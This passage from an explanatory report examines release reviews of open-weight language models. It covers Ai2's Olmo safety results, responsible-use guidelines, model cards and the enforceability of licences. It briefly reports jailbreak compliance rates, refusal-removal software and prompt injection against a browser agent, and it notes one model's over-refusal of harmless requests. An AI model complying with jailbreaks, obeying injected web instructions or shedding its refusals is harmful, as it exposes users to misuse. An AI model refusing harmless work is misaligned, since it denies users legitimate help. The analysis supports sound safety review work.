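K2-V2 has the best safety scores in the first two rows, but it also refused nearly every harmless request that resembled an attack (third row). Olmo 3.1 refused far more harmful requests than Olmo 3 and still answered most of the harmless ones. However, in the test of stereotypes, it was more biased than Olmo 3 when a question gave too little information for a definite answer. Ettinger and colleagues present Olmo 3.1 Think as an example of what longer training can achieve, so the better refusals may not have come from a safety review.

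In November, Ai2 published a model that complied with about four in five of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, and three weeks later it published a much more resistant one. The earlier weights remain on its list of released models. The safety results do not include a safety threshold for release, so they do not show whether anyone considered waiting for the better version.

The last row is relevant to Ai2's 2024 argument. Qwen 3, which people could already download, answered more of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly than either Olmo model. On this measure, Olmo 3 added little to what was available, even though Ai2 called Olmo 3.1 Think the strongest fully open reasoning model. The comparison is rough because the test uses multiple-choice questions and counts badly formatted answers as wrong.

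None of the ten tests involves retraining a model to remove its refusals. Someone who wants to misuse a fully open model may not even need to retrain it, because Ai2 publishes versions from several stages of training, including base models that have not yet been trained as assistants. Reviewers would have to test these versions as well.

A model can behave very differently at different stages of training. After its first round of assistant training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, refused 83.5% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak and answered 86.9% of the harmless requests that resemble them. The final version refused 60.5% of the harmful requests and answered 98.8% of the harmless ones. Later training had made the model more useful but less cautious, and a release reviewer should have to approve that kind of trade-off.

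Ai2 also used its own tool, WildGuard, to judge the answers in all six development benchmarks, so a systematic error in WildGuard would affect all six. Ai2 publishes WildGuard, the models and the test details, so outsiders can repeat the tests with another grader and check its safety results more easily than those of most developers.

### Review in the 2026 releases

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of releases with Olmicro, five small models for studying how language models learn. Ai2's announcement of the series describes the accompanying code, training logs and evaluation results, but does not mention a safety review, the Safety Committee or the Safety Review Board. This omission is weak evidence about whether Ai2 reviewed the models, since developers often leave internal procedures out of announcements.

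A short review would have been reasonable for Olmicro, because its largest model performed about as well as SmolLM3, an existing open model of similar size. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.5 on a set of general tests, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3. The series was also due to include agents that carry out research and use the web. These agents deserve closer review because they can cause harm through their actions as well as their answers.

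Ai2's *Research principles*, the institute's public statement of how it works, mentions a research team that studies the causes of harm in language models. It does not mention either review body, though both may still exist. Ai2's public account of safety now puts more emphasis on opening its work to outsiders. In its November announcement, Ai2 credits independent researchers with using its open artifacts to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

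## What should responsible-use guidelines say about intended uses and limitations?

Ai2 relies increasingly on outsiders to find faults in its models, and they can do this well only if they know what the models are meant to do. In responsible-use guidelines, a developer publicly states what its releases are for, what people should not use them for and where they fail. Ai2 publishes one general set of guidelines for everything it releases and adds a model card for each model, while other developers put everything on the model card.

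A reviewer can check a draft sentence by asking what a reader would do differently after reading it. If the answer is "nothing", the sentence needs a fact or an instruction.

### Seven parts, written badly and well

The table shows a vague and a useful version of each part for Fara1.5-4B, a small browser agent that Microsoft released in May 2026. The vague sentences are invented. The useful ones mostly restate facts from the model card, Microsoft's *Fara1.5-4B*, but the one about reporting is also invented.

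| Part | Gives the user nothing to act on | Gives the user something to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | "For anyone interested in AI agents" | "For developers who can isolate the browser and have someone watch the agent" |
| Intended uses | "Helps with a wide range of tasks" | "Filling in forms, shopping and booking travel, in English" |
| Out-of-scope uses | "Not suitable for every purpose" | "Do not use it to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan" |
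| Tested limitations | "May make mistakes" | "Completed between 27% and 81% of web tasks, depending on the test" |
| Conditions for safe use | "Use responsibly" | "Run the browser in a container that cannot reach your files, and list the sites it may visit" |
| Reporting problems | "We welcome feedback" | "Send the model version, the task and a screenshot to this address" |
| Version and date | "Updated from time to time" | "Covers Fara1.5-4B, released on 21 May 2026. Later versions have their own cards" |

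A description of the intended user should name the skill or equipment the user needs. Microsoft's *Model Card for MediPhi* presents a small medical language model for research use in English. On the card for a related version, Microsoft explains that research use means comparing models in tests or having an expert check the outputs. A hospital manager who reads this can tell that she would need to assign an expert to check the outputs.

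Statements about the audience can also conflict. Ai2 offers its tools for education, but its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) requires users of its websites and services to be at least 18, which excludes most school pupils.

An intended use is one the developer designed and tested the artifact for, so a reviewer should be able to find a test for each listed use. Sometimes the intended use is further development. Google DeepMind describes MedGemma, its family of open medical models, as a starting point for developers, who should validate it and adapt it to their own purpose. Google DeepMind does not intend the outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. A company planning a product for clinics therefore knows that it must do its own validation.

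Lists of out-of-scope uses often mix uses that would be wrong with uses that would not work. *VibeVoice*, the card for a speech-generating model that Microsoft later withdrew, lists both cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent and generating speech in any language except English and Chinese. Someone might reasonably fine-tune the model for Welsh, test it and publish the result, but cloning a voice without consent does not become acceptable when the model gets better at it. Separate lists of unsupported and unacceptable uses would make the difference clear.

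A description of a tested limitation covers what went wrong, how often, and in what conditions. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticise cards that include the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe the tests or the failures. Nobody can reproduce such a claim or use it to estimate a risk. In their template, developers record how the model responded to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play and gradual escalation, along with the size of the test set and who or what judged the answers.

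The template also has a separate space for what the developer did not test, which is useful because readers may otherwise assume the model has no problems in areas the developer doesn't mention. The *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, for example, states that Google has not evaluated the model for multi-turn conversations, so anyone building a medical chatbot on it has to test that first.

Conditions for safe use have to be ones that a downloader can meet. Microsoft recommends that people run Fara1.5-4B in a container, restrict it to approved sites, keep a person ready to stop it and use the exact system prompt from training. Users can do all of this on their own machines. By contrast, the safeguards on the VibeVoice model card include logging requests to detect patterns of abuse. Microsoft cannot log what people do with downloaded weights, so readers could wrongly believe that someone is watching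 for misuse.

Guidelines need to say what the reporting address is for. On the Fara1.5-4B card, Microsoft gives an address for information requests under the EU AI Act "and related inquiries". A user whose agent has just ordered the wrong item might not realise that she can write there. The VibeVoice team was much clearer, inviting reports of unexpected or offensive behaviour and promising to update the model's page in response.

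Guidelines should give the dates of both the model version and the text, because a developer may discover a fault long after release and correct the model card without changing the weights. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers biology models and datasets for scientific research, gives the exact date of its last update.

### Ai2's guidelines of June 2024

Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) apply to its models, datasets, programming interfaces and applications. Ai2's website still has the June 2024 version, although the institute has since released several generations of models and begun work on agents that use the web. The guidelines cover automated posting on social media but include nothing else specific to agents that act on websites.

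Ai2 intends its tools for research and education, and more specifically for fundamental research about AI. Commercial developers can tell from this that Ai2 did not build the tools as finished products. But the intended users could include both a professor studying training data and a teacher who wants help with a worksheet, and the text does not distinguish what each can expect.

Ai2's guidelines also require users to evaluate all outputs critically and never rely on them without their own research or consultation. Ai2 adds that its tools cannot replace qualified professionals. This advice is sound, but it applies equally to every output of every model. A user with ten minutes to check a page of text would benefit more from knowing whether the model most often gets names, dates or citations wrong. Ai2 refers users to the model card for that information.

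Most of the text is a list of disallowed uses in seven groups. For each group, the last column of the table gives an invented case that the wording seems to forbid or at least leave in doubt.

| Group | Examples from Ai2's list | A case that is hard to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and threats | Inciting violence, glorifying self-harm | A novel whose narrator glorifies self-harm |
| Antisocial and antidemocratic uses | Harassment, attempts to influence political decisions or opinions | A resident's letter asking the council for a pedestrian crossing |
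| Deceit | Phishing, unsolicited emails | A student's first email to a professor about a doctoral place |
| Attacks on security or privacy | Malicious code, extracting personal information from models | A hospital checking whether its own model reveals patients' details |
| Unsafe unsupervised uses | Automated posting on social platforms | A clearly labelled account that posts flood warnings |
| Decision-making | Profiling people by protected characteristics, social scoring by public authorities | An audit that infers applicants' gender to look for discrimination |
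| Other | Tools for academic dishonesty, political campaigning or lobbying | A patients' charity asking for a change in the law |

Ai2 would probably not object to most of these cases, but even careful readers can't be sure, and others may conclude that the whole list is not meant seriously. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers. Chae and colleagues cite his work for the view that such restrictions are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if most people agree that the conduct is wrong. Ai2's bans on fraud, malware and sexual exploitation easily meet that last condition, but its ban on attempts to influence political opinions does not, because people do that legitimately every day.

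Two of the bans forbid users to belittle victims of serious harm or perpetuate racism or sexism, "even if unintentional". Users can choose not to attempt these things, but they cannot promise that the model will never do them. The base version of the first OLMo model failed its toxicity test about four times in five, so someone who built an application on it could quickly break the guidelines without knowing it.

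The concern behind the ban is reasonable, since a racist answer hurts people whether or not anyone intended it. Ai2 could address it by asking developers for precautions instead of a result, so that they would know whether they had complied. For example, it could ask them to test their application for demeaning answers about common groups before launch, give users a way to complain, and correct or withdraw a feature that keeps failing.

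### The research exemption

None of the bans applies to "Research Use", which Ai2 defines only as use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". There is good reason for some exemption, because safety researchers have to make models produce phishing emails and hateful text to find out how easily the models do so. A strict ban would stop careful researchers and have little effect on anyone else. A broad exemption also spares Ai2 from judging individual projects.

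The definition leaves several questions open:

- Does "development" include a company's work on a commercial product?
- Does "sole purpose" exclude an academic who also hopes to start a business?
- Does the exemption cover a field experiment that sends generated political arguments to strangers who do not know they are taking part?
- Who decides whether a hobbyist's project is scientific?

As written, the exemption lifts every ban, including those on harassment and extracting personal information. Research ethics rules and the law would still restrict the field experiment, but Ai2's guidelines apparently would not. The exemption also omits education, one of the two purposes Ai2 names at the start. A doctoral student may generate a phishing email to test a filter, but it is unclear whether a lecturer may generate the same email to show a class what to look for.

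Cohere, which sells access to language models, takes a more precise approach in its *Usage Guidelines*. It allows people to deliberately attack its interface to test it. Testers must immediately report any output that breaks the guidelines, and may use that output only to document the test responsibly. A developer of open weights could adapt this by exempting research and teaching, provided that researchers and teachers expose no outsider to the harmful output, protect any personal data they uncover and report serious faults to the developer.

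### A list written for a hosted model

Cohere's guidelines also help explain why Ai2's list is hard to apply. The two lists match almost word for word, including the phrase about unintentional harm, and Cohere's seems to be older. Ai2 added bans on malicious code, political campaigning and lobbying, as well as the research exemption.

The wording caused fewer difficulties for Cohere. Every developer had to describe an intended application and get Cohere's approval before using the interface, so an employee could decide whether a flood-warning account was acceptable. OpenAI's *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* proposed pairing usage guidelines with this kind of control, including approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. People who download weights don't need approval, so they have to interpret the list themselves. Both lists also include a right to end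 access for harms they do not mention, but that right has little effect on someone who already has a copy.

Cohere has since written narrower definitions for some bans. Its *Usage Policy* defines predictive policing as assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime, and it bans deepfakes that mislead, deceive or harm. Borrowing another developer's list can save a small institute weeks of work, but the reviewers should still check each line and remove anything that a downloader could not apply without asking for clarification.

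Ai2 also promises that changes to the guidelines will not apply retroactively to tools people have already accessed or used. That gives researchers some certainty, because a new ban cannot apply to those tools midway through a three-year project. But downloaders then need the text from the day of the download, so the developer should number each version and keep the old ones online. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Ai2's general terms, which incorporate the guidelines and treat continued use of Ai2's services as acceptance of any changes.

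### Short disclaimers and a detailed card

Apple's statement for OpenELM, a family of small language models that it released with weights, training code and logs, is much shorter. In four sentences, *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) warns that the models come "without any safety guarantees" and may produce inaccurate, harmful or biased outputs, so users should test them thoroughly and add suitable filters. The statement is honest and clearly makes no claim of safety, but it doesn't identify which harms to test for first or which filters might help.

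Apple had at least one result that would have helped. Mehta and colleagues ran a test called CrowS-Pairs, in which a model chooses between two sentences, one of which expresses a social stereotype more strongly. The largest OpenELM model chose the more stereotyped sentence in 73% of the pairs, whereas a model with no preference would choose it in half. The results table averages this figure with accuracy scores, so a stronger preference for stereotypes raised the model's average.

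Apple could have turned the result into a short, useful warning without running new experiments: "In a test of social stereotypes, the largest model preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 73% of pairs. Test for this before using the model to write about people."

Salesforce attaches a similarly short notice to some of its research releases. In it, the company says it has not designed or evaluated the release for every downstream purpose, recommends that readers check accuracy, safety and fairness, and refers them to its acceptable use policies. Microsoft uses almost the same sentence about downstream purposes for its medical research models, and Awadallah and colleagues included a version of it on the card for Fara-7B, the browser agent of November 2025. A sentence general enough to fit both a medical model and a browser agent can't help anyone use either safely.

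The Fara-7B card had only two other entries under out-of-scope uses: users must obey the law, and the model supports only English. It described the tasks the model refuses as violations of a "usage policy", but its entry for an acceptable use policy was "N/A". The Fara1.5-4B card, published six months later, is far more specific. Microsoft rules out using the agent for legal, health or financial advice where a wrong action could cause harm, for decisions about housing, employment or credit, or without isolation where it can reach sensitive accounts. The card also warns that instructions hidden in a web page can redirect the agent, and that one wrong click early in a task can lead to further errors.

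The newer card still has faults that a reviewer should have caught. Microsoft recommends running the model in its own application, MagenticLite, for "both research and production". Further down, the card says production use is out of scope without additional testing and safeguards. The two statements are compatible if every production user adds those tests and safeguards, but a hurried reader may see only the first.

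Microsoft also lists what its safety tests covered, such as jailbreaks and harmful content, but not the results. It calls the variation between runs "non-trivial" but gives no figure. The most useful limitation, the 27% completion rate on Microsoft's own set of web tasks, appears in a table of benchmark scores, not in the list of known limitations.

A short notice can be enough for a corrected dataset or a small code library, but it should still include one thing the developer tested, with the result, and one important thing the developer did not test.

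### Dividing the work between guidelines and card

A developer with 40 releases a year does not want to rewrite its position on fraud for each one, and a general text cannot include every model's error rate. Chae and colleagues suggest that the card should describe the model, an acceptable use policy should state what people may and may not do with it, and the licence should set out legal rights and duties. Their card template leaves out rules of conduct and refers readers to the policy.

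The general guidelines should contain only sentences that will still apply when the developer releases its next model, such as "Do not use our models to defraud people." A sentence such as "The model invents 0.7% of its citations" belongs on the model card, because it could become false with the next release.

Both the guidelines and the model card should cover misuse, because readers of a general ban may not think of the misuses that a particular model makes easy. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* gives examples of misuse that the company intends to be "more model-specific and tangible" than those in its guidelines. One is astroturfing, in which someone uses generated text to create a false impression of public opinion. A card for a speech model would instead need an example about telephone fraud.

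The division works only if readers of one document can find the other. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models they studied, so many people may be using them without knowing about the policy.

The guidelines and the model card must also agree with each other. OLMo's card, for instance, once seemed to allow the legal advice that another Ai2 document ruled out. A reviewer should compare the guidelines with the card before each release, and one of the two documents should state which takes priority if they conflict.

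A developer who fine-tunes a model may copy the original model card, including safety results that no longer apply. Chae and colleagues recommend that the developer link to the original card and write a new one, with new safety tests after any significant change. The original developer can also note beside the results that they apply only to the original version.

### How complete are model cards?

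Several recent studies have used different methods to examine what cards on Hugging Face contain. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. They measured safety content by searching for keywords. *Learning From the Best* (2026) also used keywords, on 18 cards sampled from the most-downloaded and most-liked models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards by whether each topic was absent, mentioned or covered in detail.

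For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues had four people read the cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models but counts only machine-readable entries.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75% |
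| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | About 98,000 models | Machine-readable technical limitations | 17% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 text classifiers | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |

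The highest figure is probably an overestimate. Chae and colleagues used a keyword list that treats "capabilities" as a sign of information about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "availability" as a sign of information about security. A developer who only promoted a model's capabilities could therefore be counted as having discussed its dangers.

The lowest figure may overstate the problem for most users. In the group that Kadasi and colleagues studied, the 100 most popular models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. Hardly anyone used the other 400, many of which may be exercises or abandoned experiments. The study of 98,000 models has a different limitation, which is that it found no entries for intended use even though many developers describe intended uses in ordinary sentences on their cards.

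The studies that examined quality are more informative. Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90% of cards covered the model's architecture and test scores, while developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Information about use appeared under 97 different headings, so models are hard to compare even when the information exists. Kadasi and colleagues tested the classifiers and concluded that about 88% of the developers had overstated their models' performance. Reviewers therefore have to check a card's claims against results, even when the card is complete.

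Popularity does not seem to lead to better documentation. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. Which developer made the model mattered much more, and Meta and Google generally included more safety terms than Qwen. This suggests that a developer's internal habits shape its cards more than demand from users does, and an in-house review can change those habits.

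None of these studies measured whether a better card changes what users do, and Chae and colleagues list this as an open question. They discuss evidence that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people, but reply that model card readers have more technical knowledge. That is true of many developers but less true of a doctor who installs a medical model at home. Their template has eight main sections and dozens of boxes to tick. A half-page summary at the top of the card, with the full results below it, would serve both kinds of reader.

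### A draft for the medical-literature model

The institute's reviewers write such a summary for version 1.1 of the literature model, which the team made after the hospital librarian's report about retracted articles. All the figures in this example are invented. The repeated tests give the same results as they did for the first release. The reviewers also run the retraction test with two kinds of search software, and find that 1% of summaries rely on a retracted article without mentioning the retraction when the model uses the team's updated software, compared with 4% when it uses ordinary software.

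The reviewers first convert the results into terms users would recognise. The model invents 0.7% of its citations. If the errors are independent, a summary with ten citations has about a 7% chance of including at least one invented article (1 − 0.993¹⁰), or roughly one summary in 15. They restate the 9% of summaries that omit contrary trials as one in 11. They then add an instruction to each limitation.

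> **Literature model, version 1.1 (14 September 2026)** is for doctors, pharmacists, medical librarians and researchers who can read a clinical study, and for developers who build search tools for them. It is intended for finding published medical articles in English and summarising them with citations. It should not be used to choose a treatment or dose, or to answer patients' questions, and nobody has tested it in a clinic or in other languages. About one summary in 15 with ten citations includes an article that does not exist, so users should open every article before relying on it. About one summary in 11 leaves out a trial with contrary results, so users should search separately for such trials before drawing a conclusion about a treatment. About one summary in 100 relies on a retracted article without mentioning the retraction. Without the institute's search software, this rises to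 four in 100, so users should check every article against a retraction list. The model gave a dose in reply to 4% of patients' questions, and a copy retrained not to refuse did so in reply to 23%. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should repeat the published dosing test before their version is used. Problem reports should go to the address on this card and include the version, the question and the answer, but no patient's details. The institute will reply within two working days. Version 1.0 relied on retracted articles in 6% of summaries and should be replaced. The institute's general guidelines also apply.

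The reviewers leave the results on case reports and hazardous biology out of the summary because a doctor could not use either. They put both with the full test results further down the card, where other developers and safety researchers can find them.

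## Do the guidelines bind people who already have the weights?

The summary on the literature model's card ends by stating that the institute's general guidelines also apply. That statement alone is probably not legally binding on anyone. Developers try to influence how people use a model through advice, website terms, a licence and technical limits on access, which all work differently. The table covers the legal position in the United States, the subject of most published legal analysis.

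| Tool | Whom it binds | What counts as acceptance | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a model card | Nobody | Nothing | Make the advice clearer |
| Website terms | Users of the site who had fair notice of the terms | Clicking "I agree", or sometimes signing in beside a clear notice | Close the account or sue for breach of contract |
| Licence on the weights | Everyone who copies the weights, if copyright protects them; otherwise only people who agreed | Using the permission, or agreeing to a contract | End the permission, ask hosting sites to remove copies, or sue |
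| Technical limit on access | No legal duty, but it stops people who do not yet have a copy | Logging in, giving details or getting approval | Refuse further downloads |

### What counts as agreement

Website terms are a contract, so they bind only users who have agreed to them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe three arrangements that a US appeals court recently distinguished. Under "clickwrap", the user has to click to accept the terms, and courts enforce them. Under "browsewrap", the terms are somewhere on the site and supposedly bind every visitor, but courts do not enforce them. A "sign-in-wrap" puts a notice beside the sign-in button without asking for separate agreement, and its legal force falls between the other two.

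Meta requires people to click to accept its terms before they can download official copies of its Llama models. But people regularly upload copies of open models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. The Llama 4 use policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it. That clause looks much like browsewrap when applied to someone who got the weights from a stranger's copy and never saw the policy.

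### Why copyright matters so much

A licence can bind people who never agreed to a contract, as open-source software licences do. If copyright protects a work, nobody may copy it without permission, and the licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Someone who copies the work but ignores the conditions infringes copyright, even if they never clicked to accept them.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for model weights. US copyright protects human expression, but a training algorithm sets the weights. The weights also function as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures. A developer could argue instead that the weights are a compilation of its training data, but most developers don't own that data, and the argument would help the authors suing them for copying it. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but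 users can easily switch to other software.

If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Even a claim against those people may fail, because federal law can block contract claims that effectively recreate copyright protection for something copyright does not cover. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow terms on responsible use to be more likely to survive such a challenge than bans on building competing models.

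No court has settled the question. According to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, many organisations take a calculated risk and act as if copyright covers weights. A cautious company will probably obey a licence even if its legal force is uncertain, but the licence won't deter someone planning a fraud.

### When the weights carry a permissive licence

Suppose a developer publishes weights under Apache 2.0 and posts guidelines on its website that forbid political campaigning. A campaign consultant downloads the weights from Hugging Face and uses them to write leaflets. Apache 2.0 gives her broad rights to use, change and share the model, and she meets its conditions on sharing, such as including the licence and keeping notices. She never agreed to the guidelines, so the developer has few legal grounds for complaint.

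Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 does not allow limits on use and will often override a separate policy. If the developer asked the consultant to click to accept the guidelines before she got the weights, it would have a contract with her and be in a better position. But a court would still have to decide how that contract fits with a licence that gives her broader rights. She could also pass the weights on under Apache 2.0 to people who had not accepted the guidelines.

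Developers commonly pair a permissive licence with separate usage guidelines. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy. Ai2 released the first OLMo weights under the same licence, and its responsible-use guidelines apply to all its models. For people who only download the weights, Ai2's guidelines are probably best understood as a request.

A developer can remove the conflict by keeping the permissive licence and openly describing its guidelines as advice, or by putting the restrictions into the licence. Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for the second option. They attach the use policy as an exhibit, replace the copyright notice with a model card, and add terms on training data and on using the model's outputs to train other models. The result would no longer be Apache 2.0, so a developer who adopted it should not use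 that name.

### Why these licences are not "open source"

Many behavioural-use licences belong to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) family. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, "open" in an OpenRAIL licence means that people can use the work for free and share it. Anyone who publishes a modified version must also pass on the use restrictions.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, uses a stricter meaning. Its definition rules out any licence that discriminates against a field of activity, so a licence that bans military use doesn't qualify, even if the ban is reasonable. The rule follows from the free-software principle that people may run a program for any purpose. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation accuses Meta of "open washing", or calling something open source when it is not.

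The rule also makes it easier to combine the many components of a software project. If each component had its own list of forbidden uses, the finished product would have to comply with all of them. Some combinations may be impossible. The GPL, a widely used open-source licence, forbids adding restrictions to a work built on GPL code, so a developer who uses such code may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence.

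### How far the clauses agree

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) wrote the main study of these licences, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. They counted the licences on Hugging Face, compared the wording of seven behavioural-use licences, including Ai2's ImpACT family, and interviewed four researchers who had released work under such terms.

The seven licences contained 77 clauses, which the researchers reduced to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most restricted invasions of privacy. They differed more on medical and military uses. Some restrictions were rare, such as Llama 2's requirement to tell users about an AI system's known dangers.

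Developers also word similar bans differently. One licence forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy has a longer clause that also covers threats and bullying. A company that uses both models needs a lawyer to work out whether the difference matters. One interviewee said their team had no expertise in licensing and lacked the resources to write its own terms.

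McDuff and colleagues therefore recommend a standard set of clauses with optional additions for fields such as medicine. They built an online tool with 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create just over 300 licences in its first 14 months.

### Adoption from 2022 to 2026

The first three rows of the table come from the 2024 study. The fourth comes from a 2025 follow-up by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, and the last comes from Chae and colleagues.

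| Date | Models counted | Share with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hugging Face models with a licence | 1% |
| January 2023 | Hugging Face models with a licence | 10% |
| January 2024 | 174,163 Hugging Face models with a licence | 24.0% |
| 2025 | Almost 650,000 Hugging Face models with a licence | 12.1% |
| January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% |

The share of models under behavioural-use licences roughly halved between January 2024 and 2025, but their number seems to have grown from 41,700 to about 79,000. The share fell because the use of other licences grew faster. Much of the early rise came from the thousands of people who adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a behavioural-use licence. Image generators were the most common type of model under such licences in the 2024 study.

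The 2026 figure covers only popular models and also counts policies outside the licence, so it does not show a recovery. In that sample, 17.8% of models had restrictions in a custom licence, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy. Another 61.4% had permissive licences.

Several leading developers now choose permissive terms. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists Mistral 3, the largest Qwen3 models and GLM-4.6 among well-known models with unmodified Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. It also lists MiniMax-M1, whose developer had restricted the use of an earlier model, MiniMax-01. Meta, whose Llama licence did much to spread use restrictions, released its last Llama models in April 2025.

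### Terms that disappear along the way

Even a well-drafted restriction may not reach people who use a model through someone else's application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by publishing the application under permissive terms. The figure covers several kinds of restriction, so it does not show how often developers dropped bans on harmful uses.

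Developers of the original models are careless about licence documents too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that major organisations had labelled with a permissive licence. Only 7 included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Ai2 did better than most, including both in 3 of its 79, while Google included both in none of its 116. Before release, a reviewer can check for both in a minute.

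The reviewer should also check the licence of any model the project started from. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller models on other companies' models and published them under the MIT licence, but the terms of the base models still apply. If the literature model had been built on a model with an OpenRAIL licence, the institute would have had to pass on that licence's restrictions, whatever its own guidelines allowed.

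### Gated downloads

In a gated download, the user must log in, give details or accept terms before getting the weights. Some downloads are approved automatically once the user fills in a form. Others need a person's approval, as with the first Llama model in 2023, which Meta gave to researchers case by case.

Unlike a link on a model card, a gate gives the developer evidence that a particular person accepted particular terms. It also slows casual misuse slightly and creates a list of people to warn about faults. The literature team could write to only 60 users about retracted articles because nobody else had left an address. However, a gate will make some legitimate users give up, and the developer has to look after the personal details it collects.

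The gate controls only the official download. Anyone who has passed it can post the weights elsewhere, where others can get them without agreeing to anything. People can also easily use false names and throwaway email addresses if nobody checks the forms.

A gate can also fail at the official source. Ai2 asked WildGuard's users to accept guidelines, but the link to them was broken, as Mihaiii reported. It isn't clear how long the link had been broken or how many people had accepted the guidelines in that time.

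A user who clicked during that period could argue that she had no fair chance to read what she was accepting. Ai2 might reply that she could have found the guidelines elsewhere or asked for them. To avoid this dispute, the developer should show the full text on the download page, include a copy with the weights, and record which version each user accepted.

### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

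Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had sued for damages or an order to stop a use. No court seems to have publicly ruled yet on whether a ban on harmful uses binds someone who downloaded open weights.

The closest case is from May 2026, when Meta's representatives sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small project whose software removes refusals from language models. The project took down all its modified Llama models from the accounts it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises the project's statement. It also set up a copy of its site in Germany and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on a single host.

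Meta's legal notice to Heretic had an effect without a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence that use restrictions are enforceable. Meta's exact claims are not public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, so the complaint may have concerned another part of the licence. A volunteer project might also give in to a large company's demands whether or not they were legally valid. Meta can terminate the Llama licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta cannot check whether people who downloaded Heretic's versions have done so.

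### Are unenforced terms worth having?

Critics regard these terms as largely symbolic because a developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. According to the 2025 follow-up study, existing scanners can help find projects that use a model but may not reveal whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose. Developers have more control over models they host, but Klyman reported in 2024 that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

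The terms may also deter legitimate research without preventing misuse. For example, a university researcher may drop a plan to test whether a model can produce disinformation because a clause seems to forbid it, while a propagandist ignores the clause. Henderson and Lemley argue that legislators, rather than private companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they warn governments against relying on the terms. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models in areas such as healthcare and housing, Meta replied in part that its Llama 2 policy prohibited certain high-risk uses.

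Defenders reply that terms can be useful even if no court enforces them. Chae and colleagues expect them to set shared standards, make people stop and think when they download a model, and give hosting sites a basis for removing models that people repeatedly misuse. A site's staff can act more easily on a report that a modified model breaks its licence than on a general complaint that it is harmful. But the site can also remove the model under its own rules, so the developer's terms are helpful but not essential.

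The argument about honest users is stronger. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley tells companies that the licence is the first legal issue to examine before they deploy an open-weight model. It advises them to check for restrictions on use and to look into the history of any version modified by someone else. A company that follows this advice will read the restrictions and may change its plans, even if nobody would ever sue it. There seem to be no studies of how often this happens or whether restricted models are misused less.

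Review teams should therefore assume that a ban on harmful uses does very little to prevent deliberate misuse. If a model is too dangerous to publish under Apache 2.0, adding a clause against building weapons does not make it safe. Terms can do more to prevent accidents, because a hospital or software company has good reason to follow clear instructions.

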